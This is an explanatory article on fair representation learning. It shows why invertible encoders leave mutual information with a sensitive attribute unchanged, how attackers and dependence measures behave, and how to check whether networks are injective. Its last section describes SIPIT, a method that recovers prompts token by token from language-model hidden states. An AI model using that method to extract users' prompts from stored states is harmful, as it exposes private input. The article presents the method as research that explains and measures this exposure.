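# Invertible transformations, mutual information and the removal of sensitive attributes from representations

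## What it means to remove a sensitive attribute

Fair representation learning is a family of methods, mostly using neural networks, that rewrite data about people so that the new version no longer reveals a sensitive attribute S, such as sex or race. A function f, called the encoder, turns the original data X into a representation Z = f(X), and other people then receive Z instead of X.

A theorem limits what these methods can do. If the encoder is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always produce different outputs, then its output Z carries exactly as much information about the sensitive attribute S as its input X. Training longer or using a larger network does not change this. But applying the theorem to a real encoder requires defining "information about S" and being clear about what "remove" means, since the word is used for several different results.

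### The producer and the user

*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes three parties. A data producer holds X and S and publishes Z. A data user trains a model on Z to predict a target Y and uses the model to make decisions. A regulator checks that this use is fair. In the paper's loan example, the producer is a credit bureau, the user is a bank, Y is whether the borrower defaults, and the regulator is a government authority. The producer may never see Y, since the loan records belong to the bank. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2019) considers an owner who has to release data without even knowing what tasks people will use it for.

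This is harder than training one fair classifier, because the producer has no control over the models that come later. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes indifferent users, who want accurate predictions and do not care whether they are fair, from adversarial users, who set out to discriminate by S. If the producer can limit how unequally an adversarial user treats the groups, the same limit applies to an indifferent user, who cannot treat them more unequally by accident than someone else could on purpose.

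Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, regard this division of labour as the only advantage unique to fair representation learning. They think better-understood methods may currently be preferable when the goal is only to allocate loans or interviews fairly. The case for publishing Z therefore depends largely on the claim that S has actually been removed from it.

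### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting S from the table before publishing it is usually not enough, because other columns can still reveal S. Cerrato and colleagues give the example of ZIP code and ethnicity in the United States. Lenders have exploited the same link in "redlining", which McNamara and colleagues describe as using an applicant's neighbourhood as a proxy for race or class.

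A sensitive attribute can be predicted from many columns that are each only weakly correlated with it. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when the chapter was written. One such fact is weak evidence about any one person, but a browsing history contains many. Suppose that a feature is normally distributed in each of two equally large groups, with the same standard deviation and with means one fifth of a standard deviation apart. The best guess of a person's group from that feature alone is right 54% of the time. With 100 independent features of this kind, the best guess is right 84% of the time, and with 400, 98%.

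Deleting the column for the sensitive attribute S can leave a trained classifier almost unchanged. If the classifier relied on S, a version retrained without it will tend to pick up the same signal from the other features, X. The producer has to change X and needs a way to measure how much information about S remains.

### Entropy and mutual information

The usual measure comes from information theory. The entropy of S is the uncertainty about S before anyone looks at the data:

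H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

The unit is the bit. When S has two values, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy depends only on p, and the usual notation for it is h(p). It is 1 bit when p = 0.5 and zero when S is certain. The conditional entropy H(S|Z) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once Z is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Z and S are independent (proved in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Information measures*). Independence means that P(S=1|z) is the same for every value z, so seeing Z never changes the odds that S=1.

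For example, let X be the district where a person lives. The four districts, a, b, c and d, have equal populations but different shares of residents with S = 1. X does not contain S, so the producer has already removed S in the sense of deleting its column.

| District x | P(X=x) | P(S=1 given x) | P(x given S=1) | P(x given S=0) | Entropy of S within x, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.469 |
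| b | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.881 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.881 |
| d | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.469 |

The average of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 is 0.5, so the two groups are equally large and H(S) = 1 bit. The average of the last column is H(S|X) = 0.675 bits. The mutual information between the district and S is therefore I(X;S) = 1 − 0.675 = 0.325 bits, about a third of H(S).

If an encoder computes Z from X without access to S, with or without added random noise, then I(Z;S) ≤ I(X;S) by the data processing inequality. The encoder can lose information about S but cannot add any. The inequality can fail if the encoder reads S, since it could then copy S into Z.

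The inequality also applies after publication, so nothing the user computes from Z can contain more information about S than Z does. But a user who combines Z with other data about the same people may learn more about S. The MIT notes include a standard coin-flip example that applies here. Let Z and W be two independent fair coin flips, and let S be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Z and W are each independent of S, but together they determine it.

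### Statistical distance and the best attacker

A producer will often want to know how accurately someone could guess S from Z, which is more concrete than a measurement in bits, though bits are convenient for proofs. In this literature, an attacker is a model trained to make that guess. Its highest possible accuracy depends on the statistical distance D between the distributions of Z among people with S = 1 and people with S = 0. D is the largest difference, over all sets A of possible values of Z, between the probabilities that the two distributions give to A. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap.

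The link between D and guessing takes two lines. Let A be the set of values on which the attacker guesses S = 1. With equal groups, its accuracy is

½ P(Z in A | S=1) + ½ P(Z not in A | S=0) = ½ + ½ [P(Z in A | S=1) − P(Z in A | S=0)]

The bracket is at most D, so no attacker's accuracy can exceed (1 + D)/2. An attacker reaches this maximum by guessing, for each z, the group in which z is more probable. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) proves that this rule is optimal.

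In the district example, a and b are more probable when S = 1, so the best attacker guesses S = 1 for residents of a and b and S = 0 for everybody else. Districts a and b contain 80% of the people with S = 1 and 20% of the people with S = 0, so D = 0.6 and the best attacker is right 80% of the time. By the third column of the table, the guess is right with probability 0.9 in a and d and 0.7 in b and c, which also averages to 80%.

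If 90% of people have S = 0, an attacker that ignores Z and always guesses 0 is right 90% of the time, even when D is zero. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) therefore states the result for balanced accuracy, which is the average of the attacker's accuracies on the two groups. The best balanced accuracy is (1 + D)/2, whatever the group sizes.

Mutual information and D are both zero exactly when Z and S are independent, and mutual information also puts an upper limit on D. McNamara and colleagues prove a bound that, for groups of equal size, amounts to D ≤ 1 − 2q, where q is the number between 0 and ½ whose binary entropy h(q) equals H(S|Z). In the example, H(S|X) is 0.675 bits, which gives q ≈ 0.178 and an upper bound on D of 0.64, close to the true value of 0.60.

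With four districts, anyone can compute D by hand. But Jovanović and colleagues point out that for neural network encoders, the probability densities that define the best attacker are intractable. Researchers commonly train an attacker instead and report how well it does. Its score gives only a lower bound on D, so a low score doesn't establish that D is small.

### Independence, a failed attack and equal decisions

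Saying that an encoder "removes" a sensitive attribute S may mean that the representation Z is independent of S, that a particular attacker failed to predict S from Z, or that positive decisions based on Z are equally frequent in each group, which is called demographic parity. For a bank making loans, demographic parity requires approving the same share of applicants with S = 1 as with S = 0. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two shares.

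Independence is the strongest of these and implies the others. If P(S=1|z) is the same for every z, then no attacker can predict S better with Z than without it, as Song and colleagues note. Demographic parity also follows for decisions computed from Z alone, because they have the same distribution in both groups if Z does. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) states this as a theorem that covers any downstream algorithm. But a bank that learns S from another file and sets a different threshold for each group can break parity even if Z is independent of S.

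Independence alone is also easy to achieve. The same paper observes that a representation made of pure noise satisfies it but is useless for any task. It is harder to reach independence, or something near it, while keeping the information users need to predict Y.

The converse implications do not hold, as the districts show. Suppose the producer publishes X unchanged, so that Z = X and I(Z;S) is still 0.325 bits, and an attacker's model is too crude to tell a from d or b from c. Within {a, d}, the share of people with S = 1 is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.5. Within {b, c}, it is the average of 0.7 and 0.3, which is also 0.5. This attacker does no better than chance and is right half of the time, while a better attacker with the same data is right 80% of the time.

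The same split shows that demographic parity fails as a test of removal. Suppose a bank approves everyone in a and d and refuses everyone in b and c. It approves 0.45 + 0.05 = 50% of applicants with S = 1 and 0.05 + 0.45 = 50% of applicants with S = 0. Parity holds exactly, although the producer has removed nothing. A second bank with the same data could instead approve a and b, accepting 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Even more simply, a predictor that gives everybody the same answer satisfies demographic parity whatever the data contain. Zhao and Gordon (2019) use this case in one of their proofs in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

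These goals differ in whether they concern one particular attacker or decision rule, or all of them. If no possible attacker has a balanced accuracy above ½, then D = 0 and Z is independent of S. Likewise, if every possible decision rule on Z satisfies parity, no set A can have different probabilities in the two groups, and again D = 0. Madras and colleagues show that the parity gap of a yes-or-no decision rule can never exceed D, because any such rule can also be used as an attacker, with "approve" read as a guess of one group and "refuse" as a guess of the other. The second bank's gap of 0.6 is the largest that any user could produce with the district data.

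The failure of one attacker is thus weak evidence that S has been removed, and there are two further reasons to distrust it. First, McNamara and colleagues warn that a user who cares only about accuracy on Y may prefer to test with a weak learner, since this makes the representation look fair. Second, the choice of score can hide a dependence between Z and S. Suppose that 10% of people have S = 1, and that Z splits the population into a smaller group, a fifth of the total, where 30% have S = 1, and a larger group where 5% do. An attacker that maximises plain accuracy guesses S = 0 for everyone, because S = 1 is never the more likely answer. It scores 90%, the same as it would without Z, although people in the smaller group are six times as likely to have S = 1. The dependence shows up in balanced accuracy, where the best possible score is about 72% with Z and 50% without it.

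A representation that resists one attacker can still fail against others. Balunović and colleagues cite several groups of researchers who recovered sensitive attributes from supposedly fair representations by using stronger attackers than those used in training. Removal lowers I(Z;S) and so limits every attacker, however powerful. Obfuscation makes S harder to predict for some class of attackers but may leave I(Z;S) unchanged. It reduces usable information, which is the part that a stated family of predictors can extract.

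Removing a sensitive attribute can reduce accuracy, a loss that obfuscation may avoid. If Z is independent of the attribute, any predictions made from Z alone satisfy demographic parity, and Zhao and Gordon prove that parity limits accuracy whenever the distribution of Y differs between the groups. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other default on their loans, a bank's error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 0.2 under parity, no matter how good its model is.

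## Why a one-to-one map leaves mutual information unchanged

Suppose the producer in the district example replaces the names a, b, c and d with the codes 2, 3, 5 and 1. Each code has the same share of people with S = 1 as the district it replaces, so I(Z;S) is still 0.325 bits. The best attacker now guesses S = 1 for codes 2 and 3 and is still right 80% of the time.

For any data X, if Z = f(X) and f is one-to-one, then I(Z;S) = I(X;S). The three standard proofs of this need different assumptions about X.

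### Using the data processing inequality twice

Since f is one-to-one, it has an inverse g on the set of its outputs, with g(f(x)) = x. The encoder computes Z from X without access to S, so the data processing inequality gives I(Z;S) ≤ I(X;S). Similarly, g computes X from Z without access to S, so the same inequality gives I(X;S) ≤ I(Z;S). Therefore, I(Z;S) = I(X;S).

The proof requires the inverse g to exist, but g doesn't have to be known or practical to compute. The proof also requires f to be the same function for everyone, whatever their value of S. If an encoder takes S as an input and is one-to-one only within each group, it could map a person with S = 1 and a different person with S = 0 to the same output, and the second step of the proof would then fail.

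### Comparing entropies

Cerrato and colleagues prove the result for neural networks by comparing entropies. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(X) − H(X|S). When X is discrete, its entropy depends only on the probabilities of its values, and a one-to-one map changes only the names of those values. Hence H(Z) = H(X), and within each group H(Z|S) = H(X|S). In the district example, H(X) is 2 bits. Each group's probabilities are 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05 in some order, which gives an entropy of 1.675 bits, so the mutual information is again 0.325 bits.

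This argument doesn't carry over directly to continuous X. The usual substitute for entropy is differential entropy, −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx, which one-to-one maps can change. If X is uniform between 0 and 1, its differential entropy is 0 bits, while that of 2X is 1 bit. The step H(X) = H(Z) is therefore valid only for discrete data, although the conclusion that mutual information is unchanged is true more widely.

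When S is discrete, as it usually is in this field, writing the mutual information as H(S) − H(S|X) avoids this problem. The encoder does not affect H(S). Because f is one-to-one, learning that Z = f(x) is the same as learning that X = x. So P(S=1|z) = P(S=1|x) whenever z = f(x), and therefore H(S|Z) = H(S|X), even if X is continuous.

### The Jacobian factor cancels

The third proof works with probability densities. Doubling X spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density halves. In general, for a smooth f with a smooth inverse g, the change-of-variables formula is

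p_Z(z) = p_X(g(z)) · |det J(z)|

where J(z) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of g at z. Its determinant measures how much g expands or shrinks a small volume around z. The encoder is the same function for both groups, so each group's density picks up the same factor:

p_Z(z|s) = p_X(g(z)|s) · |det J(z)|

Mutual information depends on the ratio of these densities:

I(Z;S) = Σ P(s) ∫ p_Z(z|s) log₂ [p_Z(z|s) / p_Z(z)] dz

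The Jacobian factor cancels inside the logarithm because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Outside the logarithm, it converts dz into dx, which leaves the formula for I(X;S). *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) gives this proof for the case in which both variables go through invertible maps, each with its own Jacobian factor.

For example, let X be normal with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1 when S = 1 and −1 when S = 0. At x = 0.5, the two densities are 0.352 and 0.130. If the producer publishes Z = eˣ, this point becomes z = 1.65, and both densities shrink by a factor of 1.65, to 0.214 and 0.079, so their ratio remains 2.72. With groups of equal size, a person at this point has S = 1 with probability 0.73 in either version of the data.

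### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a neural network that meets the conditions of this proof by design. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) defines it by requiring that the transformation be invertible and that both it and its inverse be differentiable. A chain of such transformations meets the same requirements, so engineers can build a flexible flow from simple layers. The name refers to the usual goal of turning complicated data into a simple distribution such as the standard normal.

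*Emerging Convolutions for Generative Normalizing Flows* (2019) writes the change-of-variables formula in the direction of an encoder, from data x to output z:

log p_X(x) = log p_Z(z) + Σ log |det J_l|

Here J_l is the Jacobian of layer l. The formula gives the exact density of every data point, and training adjusts the weights to make the observed data as probable as possible. Each layer's Jacobian determinant must be easy to compute, which restricts the layer's design.

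A current design, which *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) describes, shows how a powerful network can stay invertible. The layer processes a sequence of values in order and replaces the k-th value with

z_k = (x_k − μ_k) · exp(−α_k)

A transformer computes the shift μ_k and the scale α_k from only the earlier values x₁ to x_{k−1}. Inverting the layer starts with x₁, whose shift and scale depend on no other value. Once x₁ is known, it gives the shift and scale needed to recover x₂, and so on. This never requires inverting the transformer, so the layer is one-to-one whatever the transformer's weights are.

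If a producer uses one flow as the encoder for everyone, training therefore cannot change I(Z;S). This is true even though a well-trained flow produces values that look like pure noise, because the output can follow a standard normal distribution across the whole population and still have very different distributions in the two groups. For example, let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let S = 1 whenever X is above 0.5. The increasing map that makes X standard normal sends everyone with S = 1 to a positive number and everyone else to a negative one, so the sign of the output reveals S.

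### The general condition

The third proof uses smoothness for convenience, but the result does not require it. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) proves that mutual information is unchanged when one or both variables go through continuous one-to-one maps between standard Borel spaces. These spaces include finite sets, ordinary n-dimensional space and smooth manifolds.

The output of a one-to-one map can have more dimensions than the input. For example, a line segment can be rolled up into a spiral in the plane. All the probability lies on the spiral, so Z has no density in the plane and the change-of-variables formula above does not apply. The mutual information is still the same. *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (2024) relies on a similar theorem for piecewise-smooth one-to-one maps into a space of equal or higher dimension.

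The proof does not require f to be continuous. The argument from the data processing inequality requires only that f and its inverse be measurable, which means that every event about the output corresponds to an event about the input with a well-defined probability, and vice versa. In standard Borel spaces, a measurable one-to-one map always has a measurable inverse. Every function that a computer can evaluate on stored data is measurable, so in practice the encoder only needs to be one-to-one on the inputs that occur.

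### What else stays the same

A one-to-one encoder also preserves the statistical distance D. For any set A of inputs, Z falls in the image of A exactly when X falls in A, so the image has the same probability as A in each group. The largest difference in probability between the groups is therefore the same for Z as for X. This means the best attacker's accuracy and balanced accuracy are also unchanged, as is the largest demographic parity gap that a user could produce. Other quantities built from ratios of densities are unchanged as well. One example is Rényi mutual information, a generalisation of mutual information, whose invariance *Dimensionless learning based on information* (2025) proves by the same cancellation of Jacobians.

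In the extreme case, the two groups have disjoint supports, meaning that no value of X occurs in both. A one-to-one f can't send x₁ from the first group and x₀ from the second to the same output, because x₁ and x₀ are different values. The groups therefore remain disjoint in Z, however close together the encoder moves them, so D stays at 1 and I(Z;S) stays at H(S).

Real data can come close to this case. In the earlier example with 400 weak features, D is about 0.95, and no one-to-one encoder can lower it.

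A one-to-one encoder also keeps all the information in X about the target Y (I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)), for the same reason that it keeps all the information about S. Good accuracy on Y therefore doesn't show that the encoder has separated information about Y from information about S.

### What can change

Many common measures of dependence, such as correlation, also depend on where the values lie, which a one-to-one map can change. *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information* (2017) lists correlation-based measures, distance covariance and kernel measures as lacking, in general, the invariance that mutual information has.

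Kernel measures are popular as training penalties. A kernel k(z, z′) is a function that scores how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(z − z′)²/σ²), for example, is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within groups to the average similarity between them:

MMD² = E k(Z₁, Z₁′) + E k(Z₀, Z₀′) − 2 E k(Z₁, Z₀)

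Z₁ and Z₁′ are independent draws from the group with S = 1, and Z₀ and Z₀′ are independent draws from the other group. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) applies the same idea by comparing the joint distribution of Z and S with the distribution they would have if they were independent.

The table gives the results for three ways of coding districts a, b, c and d. The MMD uses a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1.

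| Measure | Codes 1, 2, 3, 4 | Codes 2, 3, 5, 1 | Codes 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with S, in bits | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Statistical distance D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the best attacker | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the best single cut-off | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation with S | −0.63 | 0 | −0.63 |
| Difference between group means | 1.4 | 0 | 0.014 |
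| MMD | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

In the second column the correlation and the difference in means are exactly zero, although the codes contain as much information about S as before. An attacker restricted to a single cut-off, the one-dimensional form of a linear classifier, loses ten percentage points. In the third column the producer has only divided the codes by 100, and the MMD falls almost to zero.

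*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses this effect of scale to prove that no formula can convert HSIC into mutual information. The proof takes two pairs of variables, (X₁, Z₁) and (X₂, Z₂), with different amounts of mutual information, and multiplies each Z by a positive number. As the multiplier approaches zero, the Gaussian kernel scores all points as nearly identical, so HSIC falls continuously to zero. Each Z can therefore be given a multiplier that makes the HSIC of the two pairs equal. Rescaling is one-to-one, so each pair keeps its original mutual information, and the same HSIC corresponds to two different amounts of mutual information.

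HSIC is zero exactly when mutual information is zero if the kernel is characteristic, meaning that it distinguishes any two distributions, as the Gaussian kernel does. Simai and colleagues therefore use HSIC as a penalty to push Z towards independence from the attribute, but they object to using a high HSIC between X and Z as evidence that Z has kept the information in X.

Removal is hard to judge because a trained representation rarely reaches an HSIC or MMD of exactly zero. A small positive value may mean that little information about S is left, or only that the encoder has shrunk its output. Setting the bandwidth from the typical distance between points, as Simai and colleagues do in a simulation, corrects for uniform shrinking but not for one-to-one maps that move some points more than others.

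Dividing mutual information by an entropy can also break the invariance. *NMINE* (2026) points out that a normalised score is not invariant if its denominator is a differential entropy, since rescaling changes the denominator. Dividing I(Z;S) by H(S) preserves the invariance for a discrete attribute, because the encoder does not change S.

A one-to-one map can change estimates of mutual information from a finite sample, even though it leaves the true value unchanged. Czyż and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution whose first coordinate had a correlation of 0.8 with another variable, which corresponds to 0.74 bits of mutual information. They then twisted the plane into a spiral by rotating each point around the origin by an angle proportional to its squared distance from the origin. This map is one-to-one, but the estimators they tested generally became less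 accurate as the twist grew stronger. So if an encoder is one-to-one, a lower estimate for Z than for X is an estimation error and doesn't show that the encoder removed information.

### When an encoder loses nothing

Being one-to-one is enough to preserve I(X;S), but it isn't necessary. The exact condition comes from the chain rule for mutual information. Since Z comes from X without access to S, seeing both X and Z reveals no more about S than seeing X alone. Splitting that information into what Z provides and what X adds gives

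I(X;S) = I(Z;S) + I(X;S|Z)

The last term, a conditional mutual information, is the average amount that X still reveals about S to someone who already knows Z. This is the information about S that the encoder has lost. It is zero if and only if X and S are independent given Z, in which case Z is a sufficient statistic for S.

An encoder f without added noise can therefore merge two values of X without losing information about S if P(S=1|x) is the same for both. Suppose the data record each person's street, and the share of people with S = 1 is the same in every street of a district. Replacing the street with the district merges many values but loses no information about S.

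Merging districts, by contrast, lowers the mutual information, because their four shares all differ. If the producer merges a with b and c with d, the shares become 0.8 and 0.2, and I(Z;S) falls from 0.325 to 0.278 bits. The best attacker is still right 80% of the time, because it already made the same guess for both districts in each pair. Mutual information can therefore fall without lowering the statistical distance.

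Heavy compression does not guarantee any loss of information about S either. With the 400 independent normal features, the sum of the features is a sufficient statistic for S, so an encoder that outputs only this sum reduces 400 numbers to one, yet the best attacker still predicts S with 98% accuracy. For any data, the single number P(S=1|x) is sufficient for S. An encoder that outputs only this number keeps all the information about S but may discard almost everything a user needs to predict Y.

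## Checking whether an encoder can lose information at all

The invariance result is only useful to a producer who knows whether the encoder is one-to-one. A normalizing flow is one-to-one by design, but for most other networks the producer has to check. The check only needs to cover inputs that the encoder will receive in use, including data about people who are not in the training set.

A producer can proceed in this order:

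1. Find out whether the encoder reads S or adds random noise in use. If it does either, the invariance result does not apply. Noise that operates only during training, such as dropout, does not count.
2. For each layer, compare the rank of the weight matrix with the number of values that enter the layer. If the two are equal, the matrix is one-to-one on all possible inputs.
3. Check that the activation function, which a layer applies to each value after the matrix, is strictly increasing.
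4. Check how many bits the output has, and whether any layer saturates or rounds enough to merge inputs.
5. If a layer fails any of these checks, run the encoder on as much data as possible and count collisions, meaning different inputs with the same output.
6. Where inputs collide, compare their shares of people with S = 1. The encoder has lost information about S only if the shares differ.

An encoder that passes the first four checks cannot remove any information, while failing one means only that removal is possible. Finding no collisions in a test run is weaker evidence than passing those checks, because the run covers only a sample of inputs. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) makes this point about its own audit, which found no two sampled DNA sequences with the same embedding.

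### A theorem for ordinary networks

Cerrato and colleagues apply the invariance result to ordinary deterministic networks, in which layer i computes

φᵢ(x) = σ(Aᵢ φᵢ₋₁(x) + bᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is a weight matrix, bᵢ is a vector of constants and σ is the activation function. Their Theorem 1 states that if σ is one-to-one, then I(Zᵢ;S) = I(X;S) for the output Zᵢ of every layer. They call this an impossibility theorem for fair representation learning with infinitely precise deterministic networks that use tanh or sigmoid activations.

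The theorem is too strong as written because it puts no condition on the weights. If every weight in a layer is zero, the output is constant and I(Zᵢ;S) is zero, whatever σ is. The proof assumes that each layer is one-to-one, which also requires the weight matrix to be one-to-one on the data.

Two other assumptions are less of a problem. The proof needs discrete X because it compares entropies, but the conclusion also holds for continuous X. The theorem also assumes that X reveals nothing more about S once Y is known. This is rarely true of real data, but the proof doesn't use this assumption.

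### Weight matrices

A matrix A that turns d numbers into m numbers is one-to-one on the whole space only if its rank is d, which requires m ≥ d. If m < d, as in many encoders, some nonzero vector v satisfies Av = 0, so x and x + v have the same output. Cerrato and colleagues write that different inputs still receive different representations "even if m < d", which is false for a linear layer on the whole space.

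On a finite dataset, a layer can reduce the number of dimensions without losing information. Suppose the producer codes districts a, b, c and d as the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and a layer reduces each pair to the single number x₁ + w·x₂. The outputs are 0, w, 1 and 1 + w, which are all different unless w is −1, 0 or 1. With any other weight, the layer keeps all 0.325 bits of information about S.

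A layer with one output and weights w can map two distinct records x and x′ to the same value only if w·(x − x′) = 0. The weights that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has zero volume in the space of all possible weights. A finite dataset has finitely many pairs of records, so if the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the layer maps every distinct record to a different value with probability 1.

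An encoder can also reduce dimension without losing information if the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. For example, a point on the curve (t, t²) can be recovered from its first coordinate but not from its second, which is the same for t and −t. Almost every linear map to more than 2k dimensions is one-to-one on a smooth k-dimensional surface, by the argument behind Whitney's embedding theorem. If 1,000 features vary along a smooth 20-dimensional surface, almost any linear map to 50 dimensions loses no information.

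A matrix of full rank can still lose information in practice, because it may shrink some differences between inputs almost to nothing. Its smallest singular value is the factor by which it scales differences in the direction it shrinks most. If that value is 10⁻¹⁰, the matrix is one-to-one in exact arithmetic, but a computer may round those differences away.

### Activation functions

Sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU are strictly increasing and therefore one-to-one. ReLU, which computes max(0, x), maps every negative number to zero. If the four districts are encoded as −2, −1, 1 and 2, ReLU maps both a and b to zero, and I(Z;S) falls from 0.325 to 0.301 bits.

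A ReLU layer can preserve all the information in its input. The unit max(0, x) maps both −2 and −1 to 0, but a second unit, max(0, −x), distinguishes them, so the two units together are one-to-one. To be one-to-one on the whole input space, a ReLU layer needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs. This is because, far from the origin, the units active at a point must determine the input by themselves, and a separate set of units must do the same at the opposite point.

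Newer activation functions can fail the check too. SiLU, which computes x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and is common in language models, falls slightly below zero and then rises as x increases. It gives about −0.269 for both −1.6 and −1. Cerrato and colleagues' theorem therefore does not cover a network that uses SiLU, although such a network can still be one-to-one on its data.

### Numerical precision

Computers store each number with finitely many bits, so even a strictly increasing function can give the same output for different inputs. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is mathematically always below 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic the result is exactly 1 for every x above about 17. Even near x = 10, inputs less than about 0.001 apart can give the same result. Cerrato and colleagues list saturation as an exception to their theorem, along with ReLU, noise and low-bit outputs.

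However, ordinary rounding seldom merges whole records, because even a short representation has a huge number of possible values. A single 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values. If 100,000 people received such numbers at random, about one pair would match. With two such numbers per person, the expected number of matching pairs would be less than one billionth. A network can also be exactly one-to-one in floating-point arithmetic. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) constructs one with two layers and six outputs per input.

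A producer can also calculate how much rounding is safe, meaning that no two inputs end up with the same output. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) starts from the margin m, the smallest distance between the outputs of two different inputs. Rounding each of d coordinates to a grid with step δ moves an output by at most √d·δ/2, so two outputs can move toward each other by at most √d·δ. They therefore stay distinct if δ is below m/√d. A larger step may or may not cause collisions.

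In the district example with w = −0.999, the encoder outputs 0 for a and 0.001 for d, so the margin is 0.001. Rounding to two decimal places merges the two outputs, and I(Z;S) drops to 0.059 bits because a and d have opposite shares of people with S = 1.

### The dispute over compression

Researchers argued about whether deterministic networks lose information before Cerrato and colleagues applied the question to fairness. Cerrato and colleagues recount that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated the mutual information I(X;Z) between a network's input and its layers by sorting the layers' outputs into bins. This estimate fell during one phase of training, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby interpreted as compression of the input.

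Saxe and colleagues repeated the work and found compression with tanh and sigmoid activations but not with ReLU. This would be odd if the networks were really discarding inputs, since tanh and sigmoid are one-to-one and ReLU is not. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy attributed the effect to the binning. When training pushes tanh outputs towards −1 and 1, more of them fall into the same end bins, even though the outputs still differ. The true mutual information cannot fall in a deterministic network whose layers are one-to-one. If a producer published the binned values, the binned estimate would be the right one to use.

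Amjad and Geiger identified a different obstacle, which affects networks that can lose information. If X is discrete, mutual information depends only on which inputs share an output, and a small change in the weights usually leaves this unchanged. Cerrato and colleagues point out that the same is true of I(Z;S). In the district example, I(Z;S) is 0.325 bits at w = −0.999 and at w = −1.001, and 0.059 bits only at exactly w = −1. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it can't tell gradient descent how to change the weights. Methods that train an encoder by gradient descent therefore have to minimise a smoother quantity, which can fall while I(Z;S) stays the same.

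### Language models

A language model processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector called a hidden state at every token. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that these hidden states almost surely lose no part of the prompt, even though several parts of the network are many-to-one. Layer normalisation, for instance, discards the mean and scale of each vector.

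The proof covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design, in which each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point. It extends the argument about random weights and finite datasets to a whole network:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, so there are finitely many prompts. For any two of them, the squared distance between their last-token states is a function of the model's weights.
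- This function is real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
- It is not zero everywhere, because Nikolaou and colleagues can construct weights that separate the two prompts. Random initial weights from a continuous distribution therefore separate every pair with probability 1.
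- A step of gradient descent is also an analytic map, and it cannot squeeze a region of positive volume into a set with none. The weights therefore still avoid collisions after any finite number of steps, provided that the step sizes are between 0 and 1.

The proof requires analytic activation functions, which excludes ReLU but not SiLU or GELU. All 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed meet this condition. A designer could still force a collision by giving two tokens identical embeddings. As von Strauss notes, training that clips gradients or uses low-precision updates also falls outside the proof. Real computers store weights on a finite grid, where events that have probability zero in the continuous theory can happen. The proof therefore needs support from experiments when it is applied to actual models.

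Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code. They found no collisions among the roughly 5 billion pairs in any model or layer. The smallest distance between two states in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last, both above the collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They again found no collisions, among what was by their count more than 343 billion pairs per model.

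Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits also produced no collisions in their tests. The result is a different network, but its outputs can still take a great many values. Rounding the hidden states themselves directly restricts the values they can take. Von Strauss found no collisions with 8-bit states, but 1,713 colliding pairs with 4-bit states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

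### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. The attacker needs the model and the states at every position in one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token fixed and finds each later token the same way. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, it needs at most T × V attempts, and it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

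On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. In theory, the last state alone also determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

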